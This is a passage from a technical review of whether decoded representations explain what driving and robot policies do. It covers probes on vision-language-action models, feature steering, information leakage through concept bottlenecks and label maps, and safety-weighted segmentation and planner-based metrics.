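where h contains the 4,096 numbers in one layer, W and b are the learned weights, and σ squeezes each result into a value between 0 and 1. There were 224 candidate statements about objects and 12 about the robot's action. The researchers trained one probe for each group at each of 33 layers, which makes 66 probes. Their data came from ten simulated tasks, with five successful attempts at each, and they kept whole attempts apart for testing so that a probe could not score well by remembering neighbouring frames.

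The probes were more than 90% accurate in most layers, but that figure has to be judged against how often each statement is true. If a statement holds in 5% of frames, a probe that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time. Lu and colleagues removed statements that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of frames, but did not correct the remaining imbalances. Probes on the first layer did significantly worse than the rest, which suggests that probes on later layers did more than guess the same answer every time.

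Another problem is that the ten tasks were very similar. The robot always moved one of two black bowls to the same plate, and the other objects started in the same places. A probe could get most of the answers right by detecting which task was under way and how far it had progressed, without decoding the bowl's position. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this lack of variety made the answers much easier to predict. They had also expected information about objects to appear in earlier layers than information about actions, but did not find this.

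The researchers connected the probes to DIARC, a system that reasons with explicit statements, and built a display that lets a person compare the decoded statements with the camera view while the robot works. They did not test whether OpenVLA uses the decoded information to choose its movements. They suggest that DIARC might one day intervene when the statements contradict each other, for example if a bowl appears to be on a plate and in a cabinet at once. The decoded statements would then affect the robot's behaviour through a connection built by engineers.

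### A decodable target that rarely directs the arm

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, looked for information that a probe can read but that does not determine what the robot does. They used scenes in which a robot had learned to put one particular object, such as the ketchup, into a basket. They kept the scene the same but changed the instruction to name another object that was visible and within reach, so "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" became "pick up the milk and place it in the basket".

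The models tested were two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. The table gives the share of attempts in which the arm clearly moved toward each object.

| Setting | Policy | New target (milk) | Old target (ketchup) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
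| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

The same four policies succeeded in at least 98% of attempts on these simulated tasks when given the original instructions. Nobody could have told from those scores that the policies mostly ignored which object the instruction named.

The policies did not ignore language completely. Jiang and colleagues also replaced whole instructions with random sentences like "The rusty lamp is resting next to the volcano." On the object tasks, π0.5 still completed the original task in 64.9% of attempts, down from 98.2%. On another set of tasks, with different goals but the same objects, random sentences cut the success rate of all four policies to 12% or less. This may be because policies learn to follow instructions when they can't infer the task from the scene. That would be consistent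 with the excavation experiments of Zhao and colleagues, in which a policy trained on near-identical scenes with different targets relied on its mask.

The researchers then trained linear probes on the two VLAs to see whether the new target was present in their features. The probes identified it with almost perfect accuracy both before and after fine-tuning on the robot tasks, so the information did not depend on learning those tasks.

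The probes used features at the positions of the instruction's words, one of which was "milk". Their near-perfect accuracy shows that the network preserved the word, but not that the policy had connected it with the carton on the table. A pedestrian mask decoded from a driving policy's early visual features has a similar weakness, because the pedestrian is already visible in the input image.

Jiang and colleagues looked for reasons the new target had so little influence. On the LIBERO tasks, the instruction accounted for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the input to the action-generating part of the two VLAs, by a measure based on attention (the weights a network uses to combine its inputs). In one example, π0.5's attention from the target word stayed on the old object after the word changed. Fine-tuning had also reorganised the instruction features so that they varied more with the scene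 and less with the target. The researchers state that none of these findings establishes a cause.

The behavioural result, which comes from changing the instruction and not from the probes, is much stronger. It shows that a probe can score almost perfectly on information that rarely determines what the robot does. The result concerns words, so it doesn't prove that driving policies ignore pedestrians represented in their features. But the driving planners whose plans barely changed when researchers painted pedestrians out of the image may well have the same problem.

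### Steering the features

Another way to test a probe is to change the features it reads and see whether the robot moves differently. Researchers call this steering. Suppose a linear probe reads a property as d·h, the sum of the features h weighted by the numbers in d. Adding α times d to h is then certain to raise the probe's reading. If w describes how the action responds to small changes in h, the action changes by about

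α (w·d)

which can be large, zero or negative. In the toy street scene, the probe for pedestrians has d = (1, 0). A car that brakes only for stripes has w = (0, 1), so w·d is zero. The probe's reading goes up and the brakes stay where they are.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that produces eight actions at a time. In the simulated task, the arm had to put a white mug on the left plate and a yellow-and-white mug on the right one. The researchers collected 788 states from 50 layouts, and in 404 of those states they executed 32 candidate action sequences to see what each did.

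Their probes predict both where the mugs are now and how a given sequence of actions would move them. The predictions of movement had an R² of 0.90 to 0.98 on attempts not used to train the probes. (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect.) The policy's last layer therefore contains information about how actions affect objects, in a form that a simple probe can read.

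They then compared several directions in which to push the features. The most effective direction combined the probe with the action head's sensitivity to give the change in features that should alter the action in the desired way. With this direction, the white mug's height differed by 12.9 millimetres between a strong push up and a strong push down after one sequence of actions. With the probe's direction alone, the difference was 2.1 millimetres. The direction used to read the mug's current height moved it 2.2 millimetres the wrong way. When they used the direction that reads the mug's current distance from its plate, pushing the features towards "closer to the plate" left the mug 11.3 millimetres farther from it.

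Across seven quantities and 140 states, the direction that included the action head worked consistently in all but two states. The probe's direction alone never achieved more than about three quarters of the available effect. Jeong and colleagues conclude that being able to decode a quantity does not mean being able to control it. This also applies to map heads, since they decode the current scene.

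They also steered the arm repeatedly during a 2.4-second movement. Without steering, the arm finished 11.8 centimetres from the white mug. Steering towards the mug reduced that distance to 9 centimetres, and steering away increased it to 20. Steering towards the yellow-and-white mug instead brought the arm a few centimetres nearer to that mug, but the arm still headed for the white one.

Jeong and colleagues calculated the successful direction from the action head, so it was bound to affect the action. The experiment shows a way to adjust the arm's path, but not that the policy relies on the mug's position when nobody is steering it. They call the experiments a proof of concept, and those on the pretrained policy cover one model and one task.

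### Using a side output to find faults

Side outputs can still improve training, as the GIFT results suggest, and help an engineer decide where to look when a car does something wrong.

If a car drives past a pedestrian without braking, but the decoded map shows the pedestrian in the right place, the features evidently contained enough information to locate the person. More labelled images of pedestrians are then unlikely to fix the problem, and the engineer should examine the action head and the recordings it learned from.

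If the pedestrian is missing from the map, the encoder is the most likely cause, as in the first crash that Chen and colleagues describe. The engineer can check by training a new probe on the same encoder features, using many similar pedestrians. If the new probe detects the pedestrian, the fault was in the map head rather than the encoder. If several different probes fail, the information is probably absent from the features, or at least hard for the action head to use.

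The engineer learns least from the most common case on an ordinary drive, when the car brakes and the map is correct. The engineer learns more when the car brakes although the pedestrian is missing from the map, because the car may be responding to the stripes. With enough recorded drives, the engineer could compare how often the car brakes when the map head labels the pedestrian and when it misses them. Similar rates would suggest that braking doesn't depend on the features the map head uses to label pedestrians. The comparison has to match pedestrians by size and distance, since distant ones are harder to label and less of a reason to brake.

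The engineer can also change the features directly. Many encoders keep them in a grid that corresponds to positions in the image. The engineer could record the same crossing with and without the pedestrian, then run the policy on the first recording with the pedestrian's grid cells replaced by the same cells from the second. If the policy no longer brakes, the braking depended on something in those cells. If it still brakes, the result is harder to interpret, because each cell's features depend on a wide area of the image and the neighbouring cells may still contain information about the pedestrian.

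## Unnamed information carried by label maps

A policy whose only visual input is a label map can still learn to act on information that the class names do not express. Most research on this problem, called leakage, concerns image classifiers, so applying its findings to cars and robot arms is an inference.

### Concept bottleneck models

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes classifiers that first predict concepts people have chosen and named, then compute their answer from those predictions alone. To identify a bird, such a classifier might first predict whether the wings are black and the beak is pointed, then use those predictions to identify the species. If it gets the wings wrong, a person can correct that concept and the model computes the species again. Koh and colleagues found that such corrections can improve accuracy substantially.

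If x is the image, ĉ the predicted concepts and ŷ the answer, the model is

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

This is the structure of a sole-input policy, a = π(S(x)), with concepts in place of the label map. Koh and colleagues distinguish their models from those that use concepts only as an extra training task, which roughly corresponds to the side output, or as additional features, which roughly correspond to the added input. The main difference from a label map is scale. A widely used collection of bird photographs has 112 concepts per picture, while a label map gives a class to each of thousands of pixels.

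A hard concept is a yes or no, and a soft concept is a probability. Similarly, a hard label map keeps only the most probable class for each pixel, while a soft label map keeps the softmax probabilities for every class.

### Leakage in bits

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as the information that the soft concepts ĉ give about the answer y beyond what the hard concepts c already give:

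I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If the possible answers have probabilities p, then H = −Σ p log₂ p, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0.

Suppose a toddler stands 10 metres from the car in one scene, and an adult stands 20 metres away in another. Their masks have the same size and shape, so the hard maps are identical. The segmentation network gives the pedestrian pixels a probability of 0.95 in the near scene and 0.70 in the far one. The scenes are equally likely, and the car must brake only in the near one.

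A policy that receives the hard map can do no better than guess:

H(y | c) = −½ log₂ ½ − ½ log₂ ½ = 1 bit

With the soft map, it can brake when the value is 0.95 and carry on when it is 0.70. No uncertainty about y remains, so H(y | ĉ, c) is 0 and the map leaks 1 bit. If the signal were noisier, and the higher value appeared in 90% of near scenes and 10% of far ones, the remaining uncertainty would be 0.47 bits and the leakage 0.53 bits.

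The policy in this example brakes according to distance, which it infers from a number labelled "probability of pedestrian". An engineer who could see the probabilities would naturally but wrongly conclude that the car braked because the network was more certain a person was there. The mistake matters because if fog lowers the toddler's probability to 0.70, the car drives on, although the hard map still shows a pedestrian in the right place.

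### Classifiers that should have been guessing

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that soft concepts can leak information even when nobody trains them to. They trained a model to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even using just two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", after removing every four and five from the training and test images. The correct value of both concepts was therefore always "no", which gives no information about whether a digit is odd or even. The model should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

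The researchers had trained the concept network first and kept it fixed, so it was never trained to distinguish odd from even. Its probabilities still varied from image to image, because they depended on how far each image was from the boundary between "four" and "not four". The second network learned to use that variation. The output for "four" had a correlation of −0.72 with the main dimension along which the images differed, and that dimension alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy.

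This works even with meaningless concepts. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of possible images and treated each one as a concept. With 100 of these concepts, a model classified digits as odd or even with 78% accuracy using hard values and 92% using soft ones.

These results make it likely that a driving policy could learn distance, lighting or weather from soft class probabilities, but they don't establish that any existing policy does. The digit classifier had almost no other information to learn from, whereas a label map usually contains plenty of properly named information about when to brake.

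### Measuring leakage

Researchers have proposed several ways to measure leakage. Makonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate the two entropies in the formula above and subtract one from the other. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare how much each predicted concept reveals about the answer with how much its true value reveals:

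CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y))

CTL stands for concepts-task leakage, and I(ĉ, y) is the information ĉ gives about y. In the pedestrian example, the true label gives no information about whether to brake and the soft label gives 1 bit, so the score is (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, the maximum. A second score measures whether the predicted concepts reveal more about each other than the true concepts do.

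Parisini and colleagues compared two models trained on pictures of simple 3D shapes. Both scored 100.0% on the concepts and on the answers. The researchers then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, which should have made no difference. One model kept its accuracy, but the other's fell by 67 percentage points. The second model had evidently relied on details of the soft predicted values that a plain yes or no doesn't preserve. By analogy, a segmentation network could have a perfect mIoU while the policy using its output depended on something mIoU doesn't measure.

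In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) start with the concepts least relevant to the answer. They train one simple classifier on the true values of those concepts and another on the predicted values, then add concepts step by step and average the performance gap between the two classifiers over the steps. If the predicted values of a few nearly irrelevant concepts predict the answer well, those values must contain information beyond what the concepts' names suggest.

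These measures would be hard to apply to a whole label map. Parisini and colleagues note that estimates of information become biased as the number of dimensions grows, and a map has thousands. Scoring one pixel at a time would avoid this but would miss anything encoded across several pixels. A rougher method is to train one policy on correct hard maps and another on the same maps plus the soft ones, then measure how much better the second predicts the expert's actions.

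### Whether hard labels stop it

Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, claim that rounding each concept to yes or no prevents leakage completely. In their version of the digit experiment, soft concepts gave 67% accuracy and hard (rounded) ones gave 51%, about the same as guessing. Parisini and colleagues go further and say that hard models have no leakage by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues disagree, and cite the 78% accuracy they got with random hard concepts as a sign that leakage "may always be an issue".

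Part of the disagreement is about what c stands for. If c is the set of hard labels that the second network receives, they carry no information beyond c, so the leakage is zero and the 78% doesn't count as leakage. Makonnen and colleagues instead define c as the annotated concepts, meaning the labels that people supplied. Predicted labels are sometimes wrong, and if the errors follow a pattern, that pattern is extra information even when every label is hard.

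A segmentation network might tend to miss pedestrians' feet in the dark. Because a correct map would include the feet, their absence indicates that it is night, and a policy could learn to drive more slowly whenever they are missing. An engineer could see the whole map, with a single named class for every pixel, but the class names would not explain why the car slowed down.

How the second network was trained affects whether it can use unnamed information in the label maps. Parisini and colleagues call a model hard if its second network was trained on the true concepts, and so had no chance to learn from errors in predicted ones. The same is true of a robot policy trained on a simulator's perfect maps, like the one that chased a person and then a chair. The one-fifth-scale truck's policy was trained on predicted maps, which contained realistic mistakes. That probably helped it cope with mistakes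 outdoors, but it also let the policy use them as clues.

Even a perfect hard map contains information that none of its classes name. A pedestrian's outline may show that they are leaning forward, and the shape of the road may reveal which junction this is. Neither version of the formula counts this information as leakage, because it is all present in c. It raises the same difficulty for the engineer as the missing feet, although a person might at least notice a leaning figure.

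### How much a label map can hold

A map of 128 by 128 pixels with six classes can hold at most

128 × 128 × log₂ 6 ≈ 42,000 bits

Label maps of real streets contain far less information, since most pixels have the same class as their neighbours. But the decision whether to brake needs only one bit, so even a tiny fraction of the total could affect what the car does. A soft map has room for much more, about 3.1 million bits if it stores six probabilities per pixel as 32-bit numbers.

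Boundaries are a good place for such information because people expect them to be slightly ragged. Suppose a pedestrian covers 10 by 30 pixels of the map. Of those 300 pixels, 76 lie along the edge. By labelling each of 20 edge pixels either "pedestrian" or "pavement", a network could produce 2²⁰ different patterns, or about a million. On average it would mislabel 10 pixels, and the mask would still overlap the correct one by 97%, which an engineer would consider excellent.

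This is an upper limit on what a network could do, and an accidental pattern would encode information much less efficiently. What a network does in practice depends on whether its training rewards putting extra information into the map.

### Frozen and jointly trained networks

The early systems that used label maps as the policy's only input trained the segmentation network first and then froze it, so training the policy could not change the network's weights. A frozen network's label maps can still carry unnamed information by accident, as the digit experiment shows, but the network is not trained to include information that helps the policy.

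Joint training can add unnamed information to the label map, because it adjusts the segmentation network to reduce driving errors as well as labelling errors, with λ again setting how much the labelling errors count. If a slightly different map would improve the policy's action, training moves the network towards producing that map, even if the difference has nothing to do with the classes. The labelling loss counteracts this only where the change would make the labels worse.

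Mahinpei and colleagues tested this by leaving out a concept. They trained models to predict whether at least two of three random quantities were positive, with concepts for only the first two. Those two determine the answer only when they agree, which happens half the time, so a model that used nothing else could not average more than 75% accuracy. The jointly trained models exceeded 90% when λ was 0.1 or less. Training had put information about the third quantity into the outputs named after the first two. Either output alone could predict the missing concept fairly well, with an AUC of about 0.75. (AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

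If a label map of a street has no class for "about to step out", a jointly trained system may similarly learn to encode intent elsewhere, perhaps in the probability of "pedestrian". The same could happen in the planner with the readable cost formula. Its network might, for example, raise the probability of a pedestrian in some cell because that makes the planner slow down on a bad surface. The formula would then show a pedestrian as the reason for slowing down. No experiment shows that this happens, and the planner performs only slightly worse when its two parts are trained separately, which suggests that it doesn't depend much on such hidden information.

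Parisini and colleagues found that raising λ reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it, and that very high values can spoil the task training. A hard map keeps only each pixel's top class, which a tiny change in the weights usually doesn't alter, so it gives the segmentation network no signal about how to help the policy. Joint training therefore normally needs a soft map, or an approximation that treats the hard map as if it were soft.

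The clearest example of a network hiding detail in a map-like picture comes from image translation. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, studied CycleGAN, a system that learns to turn one kind of image into another without matched pairs. They trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One network, F, turns a photograph x into a map, and another, G, turns a map y into a photograph. Part of the training loss is

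‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

which penalises the pair if a photograph turned into a map and back again differs from the original.

F, the network that turns aerial photographs into street maps, learned to encode information about the photograph in the map as a fine pattern that people can hardly see. G, which turns the maps back into photographs, learned to use this pattern to restore details that a street map omits. Chu and colleagues point out that this also makes the system easier to attack, because a change too faint for a person to notice can alter G's output.

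CycleGAN is trained to reconstruct the whole photograph from its map, whereas a driving policy benefits only from details that improve its actions. CycleGAN's maps are also ordinary colour images, so information can be hidden in them by making pixels slightly lighter or darker. In a hard label map, a network would have to hide information by changing whole pixels from one class to another. A jointly trained soft map is much closer to CycleGAN's case, because a change in probability from 0.91 to 0.92 reaches the policy without altering the colour on the engineer's screen.

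### The case for leakage

Debole and colleagues say in a footnote that it isn't clear whether designers should always avoid leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is often necessary. He points out that lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and that a model restricted to such a list will make many avoidable mistakes.

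His main example is a bird classifier with 22 named concepts. A model limited to those concepts identified the species correctly 47.6% of the time. A second model that could also freely use 500 unnamed numbers reached 73.3%. It predicted the named concepts about as well as the first model, and it improved when people corrected its concept predictions.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The unnamed part must supply the information that the missing concepts would have provided, and the information about each named concept must be in the part that a person overwrites when correcting that concept. To encourage this, he adds a training loss that measures the model's errors when the true value of every named concept replaces the predicted one. Without that loss, corrections had little effect on some leaky models.

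He also compared the five largest weights that each model used for each species. The leaky model shared an average of 4.31 of them with the non-leaky one. Two non-leaky models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45, and a leaky model trained without the extra loss shared only 2.01. So the leaky model trained with the extra loss seems to use the named concepts in much the same way as the non-leaky one. But the comparison leaves out 500 smaller weights, which together can have a large effect and may explain the extra 26 percentage points of accuracy.

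Espinosa Zarlenga says that when the list of concepts is incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This seems to confuse explaining a prediction with explaining the right answer. If a model decides from 22 hard concepts, those concepts completely determine its prediction, even when it is wrong, but they can't fully explain why the bird belongs to its species. An engineer who asks why the car braked wants an explanation of the model's decision.

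His argument is still a strong one for deciding which system to deploy. If a mattress lies in the lane and the map has no class for it, most people would rather ride in a car whose policy gets some hint of the mattress from odd probabilities than in one that has a perfectly faithful map and drives into it. Adding the camera image as an input makes the same trade-off on a larger scale, since the image works like his 500 unnamed numbers. He concedes that leakage may make corrections unreliable when conditions differ from those in training, which is a serious drawback for a car driving in fog for the first time.

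### Remedies and their costs

Hard labels are the simplest remedy, but they remove all the information in the probabilities, including legitimate uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues built a test in which the right answer depended on whether the concept was ambiguous. Accuracy was 52% with hard concepts and nearly 100% with soft ones. A car with a hard map has the same problem when a dark shape at the kerb has a 45% chance of being a person and the map shows only pavement.

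The proposed solution is to run the concept network many times with random parts switched off, round each result to yes or no, and average the votes. This raised accuracy on the ambiguous test to 95% and left it at 50% in the digit experiment. However, the average is again a graded number, so the same bit would leak if the toddler at 10 metres got 95% of the votes and the adult at 20 metres got 70%.

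Freezing the segmentation network removes the training pressure to encode unnamed information in the map, and training the policy on correct maps keeps it from learning to use patterns in the network's errors. But a frozen network can't adapt to what the policy needs, and a policy trained on correct maps may cope badly with the network's mistakes on the road. Ragkousis and Parbhoo suggest a compromise for classifiers. They first build a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions, using only hard concepts. They then let soft values refine a branch only where this improves the prediction, so a person can see which decisions depend on leakage and by how much. A tree with questions about thousands of separate pixels would be unreadable, but the method might work on a short list of facts derived from the map, such as whether a pedestrian is within two metres of the lane.

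Using fewer classes reduces how much information a hard map can hold. With two classes instead of six, the limit for a 128 by 128 map drops from about 42,000 bits to 16,384. The effect on performance depends on which classes are removed. Merging lane markings into road cut the driving policies' success rate by more than half. With a soft, jointly trained map, using fewer classes may even increase leakage. When Parisini and colleagues removed concepts from classifiers with soft, jointly trained concepts, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons, because the removal increased the training pressure to encode the missing information in the remaining concepts.

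Smoothing is meant to remove ragged edges and stray pixels. A simple filter gives each pixel the most common class among itself and its eight neighbours, which would scramble most codes hidden along a boundary. The filter would also erase a distant pedestrian who is one pixel wide, because at most three of the nine pixels in any three-by-three block would belong to the person. Painting solid boxes over road users removes even more detail from their outlines. This did not make driving in traffic worse, but nobody measured its effect on leakage.

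The last remedy is to penalise unnamed information during training. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that ordinary training requires each internal value to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from containing other information. They add a penalty for the distance between each value and a fixed target that depends only on the true concept. If the value has to be nearly the same for every black-winged bird, it can carry little other information about the bird.

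On MPI3D, an image dataset where the task was to name an object's shape, the strongest penalty removed all the unnamed information tested for. Accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, because the named concepts carried little information about shape and the original model had been relying on other information. A model that based its decisions on hard concepts scored about the same, 24.2%. On bird photographs, accuracy fell less, from 77.6% to 73.5%, and the model recognised the concepts almost as well as before.

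The penalty did less on more varied pictures. Almudévar and colleagues measured how much the internal values reduced uncertainty about unnamed properties. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the reduction was 18.5% without the penalty and 17.6% with the strongest version. They acknowledge that removing all unnamed information is difficult for such varied data. Street scenes are at least as varied, so a segmentation network trained with this penalty would probably still carry some unnamed information. An engineer would have to test the policy to find out whether that mattered.

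## Whether more accurate segmentation gives better control

Whether a car drives better after its segmentation network improves is not reliable evidence of whether its policy uses the label map. Driving can improve even if the policy ignores the map, because training that improves the map often improves the policy's other features too. If driving doesn't improve, the policy may still be using the map, since the usual accuracy scores give little weight to some of the most dangerous errors and can rise without those errors being fixed.

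### One missed pedestrian

Suppose a test set has six classes and 5,000 pedestrian pixels. A network labels every pixel correctly except for one distant pedestrian, whose 50 pixels it labels as road. The overlap for the pedestrian class is then

4,950 / 5,000 = 99%

This is a drop of 1 point, so mIoU, the average over the six classes, falls by about 0.17. (The error also lowers the score for road, but negligibly, because road covers so many pixels.) If the pedestrian is about to step into the lane, the car may hit them.

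Another network might find this pedestrian but miss 50 pixels along the outlines of people standing closer. Its mIoU would be the same, but the car would probably drive just as it would with a perfect segmentation map. On a real test set, where no class is perfect, raising the IoU for lane markings by 2 points could also add twice as much to a network's mIoU as missing the pedestrian takes away.

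Different accuracy measures can rank the same networks differently. *Backbone Matters* (2026) compares 52 segmentation networks on BDD100K, a collection of street images. The network with the lowest loss had an mIoU of only 42.9%, while the one with the second-lowest loss had the highest mIoU, 62.6%.

### Weighing errors by class

Shaik, Malreddy and colleagues (2023), in *IDD-AW*, proposed a score called Safe-mIoU that penalises dangerous confusions more heavily. Labelling a car as a bus is tolerable, they argue, but labelling it as road is not. They arrange the classes in a tree, with groups such as vehicles and living things, and define the distance d between two classes as half the number of steps from one to the other. Truck and bus are 1 apart, and pavement and motorcycle are 3 apart. For an important class c, the score is

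safe IoU(c) = IoU(c) − Σ (d(c, s) / n) · |true(c) ∩ predicted(s)| / |true(c) ∪ predicted(c)|

where the sum runs over every other class s, and n is the number of levels in the tree, which is 4. For an unimportant class, the sum includes only confusions with important classes. Safe-mIoU is the average over all classes and can range from −1 to 1.

Shaik and colleagues tested a network on street images from India taken in rain, fog, snow and poor light. Its mIoU was 64% and its Safe-mIoU was 51%. The gap was much wider for people in the rain, whose score fell from 48% to 15%. A penalty that large means the network gave many of their pixels labels from distant parts of the tree. (The paper gives the distance between person and rider as 1 in one place and 2 in another, so the exact penalties are uncertain.)

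Safe-mIoU penalizes the missed pedestrian only slightly more than mIoU does. If person and road are 3 apart, the extra penalty is ¾ × 50 / 5,000, or 0.75 points. The pedestrian score then falls by 1.75 points instead of 1, and the average falls by 0.29 instead of 0.17. Mislabeling 50 pixels at the edges of nearby pedestrians as road lowers the score by the same amount. The score depends on which classes the network confuses, but not on where the person is standing. Shaik and colleagues also didn't test whether a higher Safe-mIoU goes with better driving.

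*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) considers the position of objects, but it evaluates object detection, not segmentation. Its metric uses safe-distance rules to work out where an object could cause a collision, then penalises undetected objects in those zones. The share of objects found was 50% on KITTI, a set of real street recordings, and 35% in a virtual rural scenario. The safety score was still higher in the rural scenario (0.58, against 0.47), presumably because fewer of the missed objects were in the car's way.

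### Weighing errors by their effect on a planner

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, let a planner determine how much each error matters. Their method also evaluates object detectors. They run the planner once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measure how much its plan changes:

PKL = Σ D(p(x | true objects) ‖ p(x | detected objects))

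Here p(x) is the probability the planner gives to each position x the car might occupy at a given moment, and the sum runs over moments in the next few seconds. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P · ln(P / Q)

In a simplified version of the street scene, the car can only stop or carry on. With the pedestrian in view, the planner gives stopping a probability of 90%. If the detector misses the pedestrian, this falls to 10%, and the divergence is

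0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 1.76

If the detector instead misses someone on the pavement behind the car, the probability of stopping might change from 90% to 89%, which gives a divergence of about 0.0005. The detector misses one person in both cases, but the PKL values differ by a factor of more than 3,000.

The planner learned from about 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths in nuScenes, a dataset of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. It takes objects as shapes drawn on a bird's-eye-view grid, so the same method could score a label map. When Philion and colleagues deleted five vehicles from each scene, PKL was worse if the vehicles were close or fast. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), a hand-designed accuracy score, hardly changed with the vehicles' distance or speed.

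Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk also judged which detection errors looked more dangerous. They saw two versions of the same scene with different errors, chosen so that PKL and NDS ranked them in opposite order. In 730 responses about 75 scenes, workers chose the version that PKL ranked as worse 79% of the time. That is well above the 50% expected from guessing, but some workers may have misunderstood the task. One commented that the car "runs into an object", although the videos showed detection errors and not crashes. The study measured people's opinions of danger and did not test what happens when a car drives with those errors.

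*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) provides that more direct test by connecting 16 detectors to a driving system in CARLA and comparing their scores with how well the car drove. Mean average precision (mAP), the usual accuracy score for detectors, correlated strongly with driving performance, and NDS correlated even more strongly. The planner-based metrics, which take PKL's approach, were significantly less predictive. The result comes from one simulator, but it is evidence against dismissing ordinary accuracy scores altogether, at least for choosing among detectors.

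One possible reason is that the size of a change in the planned path doesn't determine how much harm it causes. A car might swing wide into an empty lane without danger, or drift 30 centimetres and hit a cyclist. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) points out that PKL assumes the consequences of an error follow the size of the change, and instead uses planners that assign an explicit value to each plan.

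PKL also depends on the planner used to compute it. If a planner ignored pedestrians, it would produce the same plan whether or not the detector found them, so missed pedestrians would not raise the PKL. A low PKL can therefore mean either that the detector's errors are harmless or that the planner ignores things it should respond to.

### Better features and better driving

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, compared the accuracy of decoded maps with driving scores. They trained planners to make their internal features resemble those of a large pretrained vision network, then removed that network, so it didn't make the finished planners bigger or slower. Two of the planners, TransFuser and DiffusionDrive, also learned to draw a bird's-eye-view map and detect other road users as side tasks, while a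 third, Rap*, did not.

The main test was NAVSIM v2, which scores plans for 12,146 recorded scenes. The score, out of 100, includes penalties for at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving the wrong way and running red lights, as well as milder criteria such as progress and comfort. Human drivers score 97.9. With DVGT, a vision network pretrained on driving data, TransFuser's score rose from 83.6 to 89.0, DiffusionDrive's from 84.5 to 91.9 and Rap*'s from 72.8 to 83.7. All three also gained 2.7 to 6.4 points in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator, but their scores there remained low.

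The table shows TransFuser's results with different vision networks. The mIoU figures come from the versions trained with the side tasks.

| Vision network | Map mIoU | Driving score with side tasks | Driving score without side tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 83.6 | 82.6 |
| Network with random weights | 30.7 | 82.0 | 80.1 |
| SAM 3 | 36.9 | 89.0 | 86.4 |
| Depth Anything 3 | 38.6 | 89.1 | 87.2 |
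| VGGT | 38.6 | 89.3 | 87.6 |
| DVGT | 39.1 | 89.0 | 88.2 |
| DINOv3 | 39.4 | 88.8 | 89.1 |

Across all seven rows, the correlation between mIoU and the driving score with side tasks is about 0.87. Among the five pretrained networks alone, it is about −0.2. SAM 3 raised mIoU by half a point and the driving score by 5.4, while DINOv3 raised mIoU by 3 points and the driving score by 5.2. The five pretrained networks' driving scores are so close that their order may be due to chance, but most of the gain in driving clearly did not require a much more accurate segmentation map.

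The last column gives driving scores for planners that never learned to draw a map. Among the five pretrained networks, these scores closely follow the mIoU of the map-drawing versions, with a correlation of about 0.91. Since these planners don't produce a map, one can't have influenced their driving. A more likely explanation is that a good vision network gives a planner features useful for both driving and drawing maps.

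The mIoU figures also obscure an almost complete failure to segment pedestrians. The overlap for pedestrians was between 0.0% and 0.2% in every pretrained version, so an engineer looking at the map would hardly ever see one. The gains came from road, walkways, centre lines and vehicles. The planners may still have had information about pedestrians, because their features also served a separate detection task.

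Zhang and colleagues got their best result from a version of DiffusionDrive that used DINOv3 and had no map or detection training. It scored 92.3, against 90.4 for the best of the recent systems they compared it with. They also show failures in which the decoded map became more complete but the planned path still differed from the human driver's.

### Similar maps, different collision rates

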